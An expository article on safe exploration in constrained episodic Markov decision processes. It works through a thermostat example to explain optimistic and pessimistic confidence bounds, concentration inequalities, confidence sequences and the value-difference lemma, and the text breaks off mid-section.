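# Upper and Lower Confidence Bounds for Safe Exploration in Episodic Markov Decision Processes

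## Why does a learner need both an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate?

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. To find a better way of acting, the program has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some may do damage. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) describes physicians who choose among therapies, some of them new. Only experiment can show which therapy works best, but a wrong choice may cause a patient severe discomfort or physical harm. A safety rule for such a setting has to hold during learning, when the program has the least information.

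One family of algorithms handles such rules by computing two numbers for every option from past data. The upper confidence bound (UCB) lies above the option's true value and the lower confidence bound (LCB) lies below it, each with high probability. The algorithm uses the favourable bound to pick an option worth trying and the unfavourable bound to check whether the rules allow that option.

### A thermostat as a decision process

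Suppose a program controls the heating of a house and must save money without leaving the occupants cold. Each day is an *episode* of H = 24 hourly steps. At each step the program observes a *state* s, such as the indoor temperature and whether it is freezing outside, and picks an *action* a (heater off, low or full). The house then moves to a new state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). The program does not know these probabilities, which depend on the insulation, the weather and whether the windows are open. Each hour it also receives a reward between 0 and 1 for money saved and a cost between 0 and 1 for discomfort. This is an *episodic Markov decision process* (episodic MDP) with S states, A actions and K episodes. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current hour, state and action, not on how the house reached that state.

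A *policy* π is a rule that gives, for every state and every hour, the probability of each action. The *value* of a policy is the total it collects in one episode on average:

V_r(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H] for reward, and V_c(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] for cost.

The average runs over the weather, the household and the policy's own coin tosses.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, state the safety rule for such a process as a ceiling τ on expected cost:

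P( V_c(πᵏ) ≤ τ for every episode k = 1, …, K ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where πᵏ is the policy of day k and δ is a small allowed probability of failure, say 0.05. An MDP with a limit of this kind is a *constrained MDP* (CMDP). The limit binds each day's policy separately, so a very warm January cannot make up for a freezing February. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, call such limits hard constraints.

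The rule applies from the first day, before the program has any data, so these papers usually give the learner a *baseline policy* that meets the limit by some amount, called the *safety margin*, ξ. In the house, the baseline policy is the old timer setting, which wastes money but keeps everybody warm.

*Regret* measures how much reward the learning costs. It compares each day's policy with π\*, the best policy that meets the limit:

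Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V_r(π\*) − V_r(πᵏ) ].

If the program ran the old timer forever, regret would grow in proportion to K. A useful algorithm makes regret grow more slowly, for instance in proportion to √K, so the average loss per day goes to zero.

### Floors, ceilings and the sign trap

Some papers write the safety rule as a minimum rather than a maximum. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the expected reward of every episode's policy to stay above a floor γ. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sets a floor b on the expected total of a separate quantity, called utility.

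A floor and a ceiling are the same condition in different units. Let c be the discomfort in an hour and define comfort as u = 1 − c. Summed over the day, V_u(π) = H − V_c(π), and therefore

V_c(π) ≤ τ exactly when V_u(π) ≥ H − τ.

With 24 hours and a ceiling of 4 on expected discomfort, the equivalent floor on expected comfort is 20.

When the safety constraint sets a minimum on the same reward the learner maximises, as in the setting of Li, Huang and colleagues, the optimal policy always satisfies it, because the baseline policy does and the optimal policy earns at least as much. The constraint then only restricts which policies the learner can use while it is learning. When the constraint limits a separate cost, it may permanently rule out the policy with the highest reward. For example, a heating controller rewarded for saving money would earn the most by switching the heating off, but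 a limit on how cold the rooms get could forbid this.

The two ways of writing the rule also often cause confusion over signs. A pessimistic estimate is the bound on the unfavourable side, which is the lower bound for a quantity that must stay high and the upper bound for one that must stay low. An algorithm computes either bound by taking the average of its data and adding or subtracting a *bonus*, which shrinks as data accumulate.

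| Quantity | Safety limit | Pessimistic estimate | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, utility, comfort | stay above a floor | LCB: average − bonus | UCB: average + bonus |
| Cost, discomfort | stay below a ceiling | UCB: average + bonus | LCB: average − bonus |

Suppose the data place a policy's daily discomfort between 2 and 5. Its comfort, which is 24 minus its discomfort, is then between 19 and 22. The pessimistic estimate of discomfort, 5, is above the ceiling of 4, and the pessimistic estimate of comfort, 19, is below the floor of 20. The policy fails both tests, which always agree because the floor is 24 minus the ceiling.

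Notation does not reliably show which estimate is optimistic and which is pessimistic. An underline usually marks a lower bound, but Liu and colleagues underline their pessimistic cost, which they compute by adding the bonus. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses an overbar for the same kind of object and calls it a "pessimistic upper-confidence bound". In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) minimise a loss where others maximise a reward, so their optimistic estimate of the objective is a minimum.

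*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimating costs as a key reason existing algorithms exceed their cost limits during training.

### Two schedules and a floor of 0.5

A problem with one step and two options is enough to show why a learner needs both estimates. Suppose the program chooses one heating schedule per night, the reward is a comfort score between 0 and 1, and the floor on expected comfort is 0.5. Schedule A is the old timer, with about two years of nightly data, and its expected comfort lies in the interval [0.55, 0.65]. Schedule B is newer, with about 45 nights of data, and its interval is [0.45, 0.85].

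An optimistic learner ranks the schedules by their upper bounds. B has the highest, 0.85 against 0.65, so the program runs B tonight. If the true value of B is 0.8, this is an excellent choice. If it is 0.45, the program has broken the rule, a risk that the upper bound does not measure. Sui and colleagues saw this problem in their experiments with GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that always picks the option with the highest upper bound. It sampled unsafe options because it places no restriction on what it samples.

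A pessimistic program ranks A and B by their lower bounds. It chooses A, which has the higher lower bound (0.55 against 0.45) and is certainly allowed. But running A yields no data about B, so B's interval stays the same and the program keeps choosing A forever. If the true values are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, the program loses 0.2 points of comfort a night, or 73 a year, and never finds out. The same problem arises in other settings. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that when agents in a sequence each pick what looks best to them at the moment, without considering what others could learn from the choice, all but a few may end up with the worse option. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) warn that a learner in an MDP that runs only policies it already knows to be safe may collect too little data to identify the best safe ones.

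The way out is to toss a coin each evening and run B on heads and A on tails. This is itself a policy, and its expected comfort is at least

½ × 0.55 + ½ × 0.45 = 0.50,

which meets the floor. Half the nights now produce data about B.

Half is also the most that the floor permits. If the program runs B with probability p, the pessimistic value of the mixture is 0.55 − 0.10p, and this reaches 0.5 at p = ½. In general, with lower bounds ℓ_A and ℓ_B and a floor γ, the largest permitted share of B is

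p = (ℓ_A − γ) / (ℓ_A − ℓ_B).

Zuo and Stradi apply the same rule to costs. Their algorithm runs the baseline with probability (w − α) / (w − β), where α is the ceiling, w is the upper bound on the candidate's cost and β is the upper bound on the baseline's cost. If we measure discomfort instead of comfort, then α = 0.5, w = 0.55 and β = 0.45, so the baseline again runs on half the nights.

The share of nights B can get depends heavily on how far A's lower bound exceeds the safety threshold. If A's lower bound were 0.51, the program could give B only one night in six, and if it were exactly 0.5, the program could not try B at all. This is why nearly every regret bound in this literature includes the baseline's safety margin.

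The half-width of a confidence interval shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, so B's half-width, which is 0.2 after 45 nights, would be 0.15 after about 80. If B's average stays at 0.65, its lower bound then reaches 0.5, and the program may run B every night. Those 35 or so extra nights with B take at most about 70 evenings of coin tossing, and in practice fewer, because B's permitted share rises with its lower bound. (Intervals that remain valid when the program checks them every evening have to be somewhat wider, which slows this down.) If B is a poor schedule with a true value of 0.46, its average falls as the data come in, its upper bound eventually drops below A's, and the program stops using it. The floor still holds during this period because the calculation already allowed for a B as bad as 0.45.

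Optimism also helps the learner avoid options that cannot be best, though this is hard to see with only two options. Suppose we add a schedule C with the interval [0.30, 0.52]. Its upper bound lies below A's lower bound, so C cannot be better than A, and any night with C would sacrifice comfort and use up safety margin. A program that explored by picking alternatives at random would keep trying C. With hundreds of alternatives, most of its regret would come from options like C.

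### What the promise covers

The coin toss satisfies the rule only because the rule applies to the policy. On evenings when the coin comes up heads, the program runs B, whose expected comfort may be 0.45. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) state that their limit applies to the policy's expected cost, not to the option the policy draws. They call this constraint more relaxed than that of Amani and colleagues, who require every action to be safe, and point out that the relaxation allows a higher reward.

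Under the stricter reading the coin toss is illegal, and the program needs some other link between what it knows and what it wants to know. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, require each chosen option to have an expected reward above the floor, and combine options already known to be safe with exploratory ones. In the house this would mean a temperature between the settings of A and B instead of a random choice between them. Sui and colleagues rely on smoothness. If the reward can change by at most L per unit of distance, then an untried option x′ is safe as soon as some option x in the safe set satisfies

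LCB(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ floor.

The safe region grows from the known options one neighbour at a time. Both methods work only where similar options have related values, which the coin toss does not require.

Even for a policy that involves no coin, the limit concerns the expected cost of an episode and leaves the realised cost open. Go back to the full day of 24 hours with a ceiling of 4 on expected discomfort. Suppose some policy produces 2 units of discomfort on nine days out of ten, and 12 units on the tenth, when a cold snap catches the house unheated. Its expected cost is

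0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.0,

comfortably below the ceiling. One day in ten nevertheless brings three times the discomfort that the ceiling seems to allow, and the chance of at least one such day in a month of thirty is about 96 per cent. Another policy that produces 4.5 units every day without exception breaks the rule, although many households would prefer it.

The probability 1 − δ applies to the learning. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every policy the program runs has an expected cost within the limit. This doesn't limit how often bad days occur, because they result from chance variation in the weather and the household, and would continue even if the program knew every probability exactly.

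Some researchers therefore want more than a limit on expected total cost. *SHAPO* (2026) also aims to avoid policies that have a low average cost but occasionally produce a very high-cost episode. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* tracks the cost so far in each episode and switches to a safe prior policy when that cost plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come would exceed the budget. This check uses the actual cost of the steps already taken, but still uses an expected cost for the rest of the episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on every step. Such a limit can be too strict. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can tolerate a short burst of high energy use but not an empty battery. A limit on the expected total is reasonable for a house, where an unusually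 cold day is only unpleasant, but it would be weak protection for the patient in the therapy example.

### From bandits to MDPs

The optimistic estimate came first, from work on the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem with a single state and a single step in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. Lai and Robbins introduced confidence bounds to this problem in 1985. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) gave the simple version that most later work builds on, in which the learner always plays the arm with the highest upper bound. A bad arm can have the highest upper bound only for a while, because each play narrows its interval. The safety check came later, in 2015, when Sui and colleagues used lower bounds to certify options as safe and upper bounds to find candidates for the best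 one. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) described a company that wants to improve its website but cannot afford to lose more than a tenth of its revenue at any time. Exploring may cost the company too much, but without exploring it cannot improve the site. The paper's algorithm uses upper bounds to choose a candidate arm, then uses a lower bound on the total earned so far to determine whether to play that arm or the default.

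Amani and colleagues then required the average loss to stay at or below a ceiling in every round, for arms whose average loss is a linear function of known features. If the best safe action is below the ceiling by a margin the learner knows, regret grows as √T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. If that action is exactly at the ceiling, their bound worsens to T^(2/3). *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) notes that their algorithm and proof do not carry over to a floor on reward. The algorithm begins with actions near zero, which satisfy any positive ceiling on a linear function, but an action of zero earns nothing and so fails any positive floor. Pacchiano and colleagues applied the limit to the policy instead of the action, and named their algorithm "optimistic pessimistic" after its two estimates. In 2021, Liu and colleagues used both estimates in CMDPs and showed that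 a learner with a known baseline can keep every episode's policy within the limit, with high probability, while regret grows as √K over K episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

In an MDP, unlike in the bandit problem with two schedules, the program must estimate how the house responds to each action as well as how comfortable each hour is. An error in its estimates for 9 a.m. distorts its forecast for the whole day. A thermostat with 20 states, 3 actions and 24 hours has 1,440 combinations of state, action and hour. Each combination needs its own confidence intervals, which the program recomputes every day, and the safety proof requires all the intervals to be correct at the same time.

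## How can thousands of confidence intervals all hold at once?

To see how wide the thermostat's intervals must be if all of them are to hold together, start with a single average.

Wassily Hoeffding published the standard result in 1963. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, put it in the form of a confidence bound. If Z₁, …, Z_n are independent draws from one distribution on [0, 1], then with probability at least 1 − δ the true mean exceeds their average by at most √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). The same bound holds on the other side, so splitting δ equally between the two sides gives an interval with half-width

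√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.20 for 45 nights of data and 0.05 for 730 nights, matching schedules B and A in the earlier example. The formula uses only the range of the distribution. Because δ appears only inside a logarithm, the interval widens slowly as δ shrinks. Cutting the failure probability a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, makes the interval only about 50 per cent wider.

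### Why the number of visits is a problem

Hoeffding's inequality holds for a sample size n fixed before seeing the data. A learner's sample sizes aren't fixed in advance, because how often it has tried "heater low at 9 a.m. in a cool room" depends on the policies it has run, which it chose based on earlier results.

This dependence distorts the average itself. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. Suppose two treatments each work half the time. A doctor tries each once, then gives the third patient whichever did better, choosing the first treatment if they tie. The expected success rate in the doctor's records is 0.4375 for each treatment, although the true rate is 0.5. A treatment that starts well is more likely to be tried again, which tends to pull its average back towards the true rate, while a treatment that starts badly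 is more likely to be left with its low average. Nie and colleagues prove that the bias is never positive for a broad class of procedures, including a modern upper-confidence-bound algorithm, and that it disappears only if an option's results have no effect on how often the procedure samples it.

*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that favouring good-looking options during sampling biases averages downward, while stopping at a favourable moment, or picking the best-looking option at the end, biases them upward. A learner may do several of these at once, so a correction in one direction would not solve the problem.

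Repeated checking makes errors more likely even without adaptive choices. Suppose the program runs schedule B every night and recomputes a 95 per cent interval every morning. Each interval has at most a 5 per cent chance of missing the truth, but the chance that at least one has missed keeps growing. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, note that companies often monitor online experiments this way, which substantially inflates the error rate. If the run continues forever, some interval is certain to miss. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the error of an average of t draws with standard deviation σ keeps returning to about σ√(2 ln ln t / t), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√t.

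### A table of samples drawn in advance

The usual fix is to imagine that, before the first episode, someone writes out a list of K entries for every combination of state, action and step. Each entry contains a reward, a cost and a next state, drawn independently from the true distributions for that combination. When the program takes action a in state s at step h for the nth time, it receives the nth entry of the list for (s, a, h). K entries are enough because each of the K episodes passes through step h only once.

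This imaginary house behaves exactly like the real one because outcomes in an MDP do not depend on earlier history, so drawing them before the run instead of during it changes no probabilities. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) uses the same construction and calls it the standard way to apply such inequalities in tabular reinforcement learning.

The program's choices now affect only how far down each list it reads, not the entries themselves. For each list and each fixed n between 1 and K, the first n entries are independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average, even if the program never reads that far.

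To make all these statements hold together, we use the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of M events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of M intervals fails with probability at most δ/M, then all M hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The union bound does not require the events to be independent, which matters here because intervals computed from the first 100 and the first 101 entries of a list share almost all their data.

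In the real run, the program has visited (s, a, h) some random number of times by day k, and its average is the average of that many entries from the top of the list. We have already bounded that average for every possible number of visits.

### The good event

Liu and colleagues prove their guarantee for constrained MDPs with this construction. Let n be the number of visits to (s, a) at step h before episode k, or 1 if there have been none, and let a hat mark an estimate from data. Their good event requires, for every episode, step, state and action,

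|r̂ − r| ≤ β, |ĉ − c| ≤ β, and |P̂(s′) − P(s′)| ≤ β for every next state s′,

where

β = √(Z / n) and Z = log(16 S² A H K / δ).

The logarithm is natural. S²AHK is the number of transition estimates, with one for each state, action, step and next state at each of K possible visit counts. The factor of 16 leaves part of δ for the other statements it has to cover. The 2 under the square root in Hoeffding's formula is missing here because Liu and colleagues allow rewards and costs to be noisier than any variable with values between 0 and 1.

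Take a small problem with S = 5, A = 5, H = 3, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Then

Z = log(16 × 25 × 5 × 3 × 10,000 / 0.05) = log(1.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 20.9.

The intervals are wide, with a radius β of about 0.46 after 100 visits and 0.046 after 10,000. If a transition occurred on 30 of 100 visits, the interval for its true probability runs from 0 to 0.76. With 20 visits or fewer, the radius exceeds 1, so the interval doesn't rule out any probability. A state-action pair can receive at most 10,000 visits at a given step, because the run has only 10,000 episodes. If the program spread its visits evenly over the 25 state-action pairs at each step, each would get 400 visits and a radius of 0.23.

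The proof divides the allowance of 0.05 as follows.

| Statements that must hold | Number of statements | Share of δ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward averages within β | 750,000 | 0.0021 |
| Cost averages within β | 750,000 | 0.0021 |
| Transition estimates within β | 3,750,000 | 0.0104 |
| Transition estimates within a narrower radius that depends on P | 3,750,000 | 0.0104 |
| Two conditions on how fast visits accumulate | – | 0.0250 |

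The conditions on visits play no part in the safety check. The regret proof uses them to add up the radii over the run.

A single 95 per cent Hoeffding interval has a half-width of 0.14 after 100 observations. The radius used for the good event, which covers nine million statements, is only about 3.4 times as large, and part of that increase comes from the noisier rewards and costs. Doubling the number of episodes adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to Z and widens every interval by less than 2 per cent. Doubling the number of states adds log 4 and widens them by about 3 per cent. The thermostat problem has 20 states, 3 actions, 24 hours and ten years of daily episodes. This makes the number inside the logarithm 28 times larger than in the small problem, but raises Z only to 24.2 and the radius by 8 per cent.

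Learning with a table still takes a lot of data when the state space is large, but for a different reason. The program has to visit each combination often enough to shrink its interval, and the number of combinations grows in proportion to S.

### Narrower intervals for predictable outcomes

Hoeffding's radius is the same for a coin toss as for an outcome that almost never varies. *Bernstein-type* bounds take the variance into account. The version in Maurer and Pontil, which they derive from Bennett's inequality, has the radius

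√( 2 V ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ) / (3n),

where V is the variance of one draw. If V is small, the first term is small, and the second shrinks as 1/n, much faster than 1/√n.

The fourth row of the table above is a bound of this kind. A transition that occurs with probability P has variance P(1 − P), which is less than P, so Liu and colleagues use the radius √(2PZ/n) + Z/(3n). With Z = 20.9, the two radii compare as follows.

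| Visits | β, for any P | Bernstein, P = 0.5 | Bernstein, P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.007 |

The Bernstein radius is no narrower for a transition with probability one half, and it is wider when there is little data. But it is over six times narrower for a rare transition after 10,000 visits. Most transitions in a realistic table are rare or impossible. For example, a room at 20 degrees does not drop to 5 degrees within an hour.

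The program cannot compute this radius, because it contains the true P. Liu and colleagues therefore use it only in proofs, and their algorithm builds its bonuses from β. Maurer and Pontil remove the obstacle with an *empirical Bernstein bound*, which replaces the true variance by the sample variance V_n:

√( 2 V_n ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

If an action has produced exactly the same reward 1,000 times, this radius is 0.009 at δ = 0.05, while the one-sided Hoeffding radius is 0.039. After 100 observations of a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, this radius is 0.22 and the Hoeffding radius is 0.12. Getting a tighter interval this way therefore depends on low variance and a fair amount of data.

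### Intervals that need no fixed K

The radius β contains K, so the program needs the length of the run as an input before it starts. A thermostat has no natural last day, and if the owner keeps using it after day K, the guarantee doesn't cover the extra days.

One solution is to divide δ unequally. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* gives the interval after n visits a share proportional to 1/n². The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so the shares have a finite total even if the run never ends. This division puts a term of order log n inside the square root, in place of log K.

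Howard and colleagues construct narrower intervals of this kind, which statisticians call *confidence sequences*. An ordinary interval satisfies

for each t, P(the interval at time t contains the truth) ≥ 1 − δ,

whereas a confidence sequence satisfies

P(for all t, the interval at time t contains the truth) ≥ 1 − δ.

As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, the key difference is that "for all t" has moved inside the probability. For observations between 0 and 1, the simplest formula in Howard and colleagues becomes

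0.85 √( ( ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ) ) / t ).

The *iterated logarithm*, ln ln(2t), grows very slowly, from 1.7 at t = 100 to 2.3 at t = 10,000. With this formula, the half-width for schedule B after 45 nights is 0.29 instead of 0.20, and the program needs about 100 nights to reach 0.20. In exchange, it can check the interval every evening for as long as it runs. More elaborate versions give narrower intervals, and one is at most twice as wide as the usual fixed-sample interval across a 100,000-fold range of sample sizes.

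No method can remove the iterated logarithm from the width, because the average fluctuates that much. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) warns that all the intervals in a sequence share one allowance for error, so a sequence that is tighter late in the run must be looser early on. The early part matters a great deal in safe exploration, because the program has to rely on its baseline policy until the intervals are narrow enough to show that another policy is safe. A formula with the best long-run rate may therefore be a poor choice.

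Confidence sequences also handle the random number of visits directly. Howard and colleagues show that validity "for all t" is equivalent to validity at every random time, however the program arrives at that time. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) applies this to MDPs by following one state-action pair and looking at the process only when the program visits it. The errors at successive visits then form a martingale difference sequence, meaning each has mean zero given everything that came before. The time-uniform bound needs nothing more, so there is no need to imagine a table. With the same S, A, H and δ as in the small problem, the paper divides δ into 975 shares instead of millions, because one share covers every visit count. Its basic radius is 0.27 after 100 visits and 0.028 after 10,000. The comparison somewhat favors this paper, because it assumes that the transition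 probabilities are the same at every step of an episode and so has fewer quantities to estimate.

When only reward is at stake, the upper bounds do not all have to hold. The factor Z in β is the same at every visit, and *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) traces the extra logarithms in earlier regret bounds to fixed factors like this. The paper proves a time-uniform Bernstein inequality in which log(1/δ) becomes log(1/(nδ)), which falls as visits accumulate, and uses it to achieve the best possible growth of expected regret, up to a constant, once K is large enough. Its upper bounds can fall below the true value, but the inequality controls how often and by how much. If an upper bound on reward is slightly too low, the program loses a little reward. If an upper bound on a cost were slightly too low, the program could run a policy that breaks the limit, so a safety check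 cannot use this method without adding a margin for the shortfall.

### What δ covers

On the good event, ĉ − β ≤ c ≤ ĉ + β for every cost, and the same holds for rewards and transition probabilities. The program can therefore take its optimistic estimates from one end of the intervals and its pessimistic estimates from the other without spending any more of δ. (It first has to enlarge the radius to allow for errors that build up over an episode, which is the subject of the next section.)

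The program also chooses its policy using the same data that produced the intervals. Dann and colleagues note that existing methods for estimating a policy's value from a batch of data offer little or no guarantee when the policy itself comes from that batch. The good event avoids this problem because it covers all states, actions and steps at once, so the intervals are correct whichever policy the program picks. Liu and colleagues begin their proof of zero violation by fixing a run in which the good event holds, and the rest of the proof is algebra.

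So δ bounds the probability of failure over the whole run. If 100 houses each run the program for 10,000 days with δ = 0.05, then on average at least 95 of them will never have a wrong interval, and those houses will never run a policy that breaks the limit. A 95 per cent guarantee for each day separately would be far weaker, because it would allow an average of 500 unsafe days in every house.

If the good event fails, the theorem guarantees nothing about that run, and in principle every policy in it could be unsafe. The theorem therefore allows an average of up to 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 unsafe days per house. The daily guarantee allows the same average, but under the theorem the unsafe days are confined to at most 5 per cent of the houses.

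The regret bound has the same gap. Zamir and colleagues explain that when the good event fails, little can be done except to assume the worst possible regret, HK. This adds δHK to the bound on expected regret, or 1,500 in the small problem. The usual remedy is to make δ much smaller. With δ = 1/K = 0.0001, the extra term falls to 3 and the worst-case average number of unsafe days falls from 500 to 1, while β becomes 14 per cent wider. Since β widens so little, there is little reason to use δ = 0.05 where an unsafe policy could do serious harm.

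In practice a failure is usually less severe than the worst case. The good event includes entries that the program never reads, and a wrong interval for a state that the house almost never enters may not affect any decision. The effect also depends on the direction of the error. If the program underestimates the cost of an action, it tends to keep using the action, and the new data correct the estimate, though some policies may break the limit in the meantime. If it overestimates the cost, it may avoid the action and collect no data to correct the mistake, the same asymmetry that Nie and colleagues describe. Overestimating the cost reduces reward but does not compromise safety.

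The program cannot detect from its own data whether it is in one of the bad runs. δ also does not include the chance that the model is wrong. The calculation assumes that the house responds to the heater with the same probabilities throughout the run. If the owner replaces the windows, the old averages no longer describe the house, and the intervals around them may be wrong however small δ is.

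## How are errors at single steps turned into bounds on a policy's value?

Each interval in the good event covers one quantity, such as the discomfort of one hour or the probability of one transition, but the safety limit applies to the expected total over a whole episode. To check a policy, the program computes that total in its estimated model of the house, so it needs a bound on how far the model's total can be from the real one.

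### The value-difference lemma

Fix a policy π. Let V_h(s) be its expected cost from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s, in the real house with costs c and transition probabilities P. Let V′_h(s) be the same quantity in a model with costs c′ and probabilities P′. After the last step both are zero. The *value-difference lemma*, which Liu and colleagues take from *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017), is the identity

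V′₁ − V₁ = E′[ Σ_h ( c′_h − c_h + Σ_{s′} (P′_h(s′) − P_h(s′)) V_{h+1}(s′) ) ].

E′ is the average over episodes simulated in the model, and the terms inside the brackets refer to the state and action at step h. The error in a policy's value is therefore the sum of the errors at each step. An error in a transition probability is weighted by the cost that follows the transition.

The proof takes one step of algebra and repeats it. For an action a in state s at step h, the two values differ by

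c′ − c + Σ P′V′_{h+1} − Σ P V_{h+1}.

Subtract and add Σ P′V_{h+1}, and this becomes

(c′ − c) + Σ (P′ − P) V_{h+1} + Σ P′ (V′_{h+1} − V_{h+1}).

The first two terms are the errors at step h. The third is the difference in value from step h + 1 onwards, averaged over the next states that the model predicts. It can be split in the same way, and repeating this until no steps remain leaves only error terms, which add up to give the lemma.

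As an example, take a day with only two steps, a morning and an afternoon.

| | Real house | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort in the morning | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a warm afternoon | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Discomfort in a warm afternoon | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Discomfort in a cold afternoon | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Expected total | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The model's total is too low by 0.12. The error in the morning cost accounts for 0.05. The wrong probability accounts for 0.06, because it moves a tenth of the days from an afternoon with a cost of 0.7 to one with a cost of 0.1. The remaining 0.01 arises because the model predicts a cold afternoon on one day in ten and underestimates its cost by 0.1. If warm and cold afternoons were equally uncomfortable, the wrong probability would not affect the total.

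If we subtract and add Σ P V′_{h+1} instead, we get a second version of the lemma, which averages over episodes in the real house, with the model's later values as weights. In the example, the pieces are then 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02, and their sum is the same as before.

### A bonus large enough for any policy

On the good event, every estimated cost is within β of the truth, and so is every transition probability. The true cost of the remaining steps is at most H. With S possible next states, the transition errors at one step can therefore change the value by at most H × S × β, and the cost error by at most β. This suggests the pessimistic cost that Liu and colleagues use:

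ĉ + (1 + HS)β.

The lemma shows that this works when its model uses this cost and the estimated probabilities P̂. Even if the estimate ĉ is too low by β, the padded cost exceeds the true cost by at least HSβ. The transition errors subtract at most HSβ, so each term of the sum is at least zero, and the total in the model is at least the true total.

This argument holds for any policy because every term is non-negative in every state. How often the policy visits each state, and how the program chose the policy, therefore don't matter. The same reasoning applies to the optimistic estimates of cost and reward.

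The proof needs the version of the lemma above, in which the later values are true costs and so cannot exceed H. In the twin, the later values would include the bonuses of all later steps and could be far larger than H, so the bonus would no longer be enough.

For the small problem from before, with S = 5, H = 3 and 10,000 episodes, the multiplier is 1 + 3 × 5 = 16.

| Visits | β | Bonus, 16β |
|---|---|---|
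| 100 | 0.46 | 7.3 |
| 400 | 0.23 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.73 |

So even after 10,000 visits, the bonus is about 0.73 per step on a cost that lies between 0 and 1. Over three steps it adds up to 2.2, while the highest possible total cost is 3. If the ceiling were 2, even a policy with no discomfort would fail the check on the last day, so the program would run its baseline in all 10,000 episodes. Reducing the bonus to 0.1 takes about 650,000 visits. For the thermostat with 20 states and 24 hours, the multiplier is 481, and the bonus is still 39 per hour after ten years of daily visits to the same state and action.

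The multiplier is larger than it needs to be. The cost still to come at step h is at most H − h, not H. The errors in a set of transition probabilities also sum to zero, because the true and estimated probabilities each sum to one, and using this would halve the HS part. But with both changes, the multiplier would still grow with S at the same rate. Liu and colleagues chose the bonus to prove how regret grows with the number of episodes. A constant factor doesn't matter for that proof, but a household would need a much tighter bonus.

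### Working backwards through the day

The program does not have to simulate episodes to find the bounds. It computes them backwards from the end of the day. Write b for the bonus at a given state, action and step. The upper and lower cost of taking action a in state s are

U_h(s, a) = ĉ + b + Σ P̂ U_{h+1} and L_h(s, a) = ĉ − b + Σ P̂ L_{h+1},

with U and L equal to zero after the last step. Averaging over the actions the policy takes in s gives U_h(s) and L_h(s). The true value cannot be below 0 or above the number of steps left, so the program may cut both bounds off at those limits.

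In the two-step example, suppose the bonus is 0.15 in the morning and 0.10 in the afternoon. A warm afternoon then costs between 0 and 0.2, and a cold one between 0.5 and 0.7. For the whole day, the upper bound is

0.25 + 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.65,

and the lower bound is 0.25 − 0.15 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15. The true total, 0.52, lies between them. The width of 0.50 is twice the morning bonus plus the average width of the afternoon intervals. In general,

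U_h − L_h ≤ 2b + Σ P̂ (U_{h+1} − L_{h+1}),

so the width for a whole episode is at most twice the sum of the bonuses that the policy meets in the model.

### Why the lower bound is harder

The bonus includes the factor S because it allows for every transition probability being wrong in the worst possible direction. The program can avoid this factor when computing an upper bound on reward.

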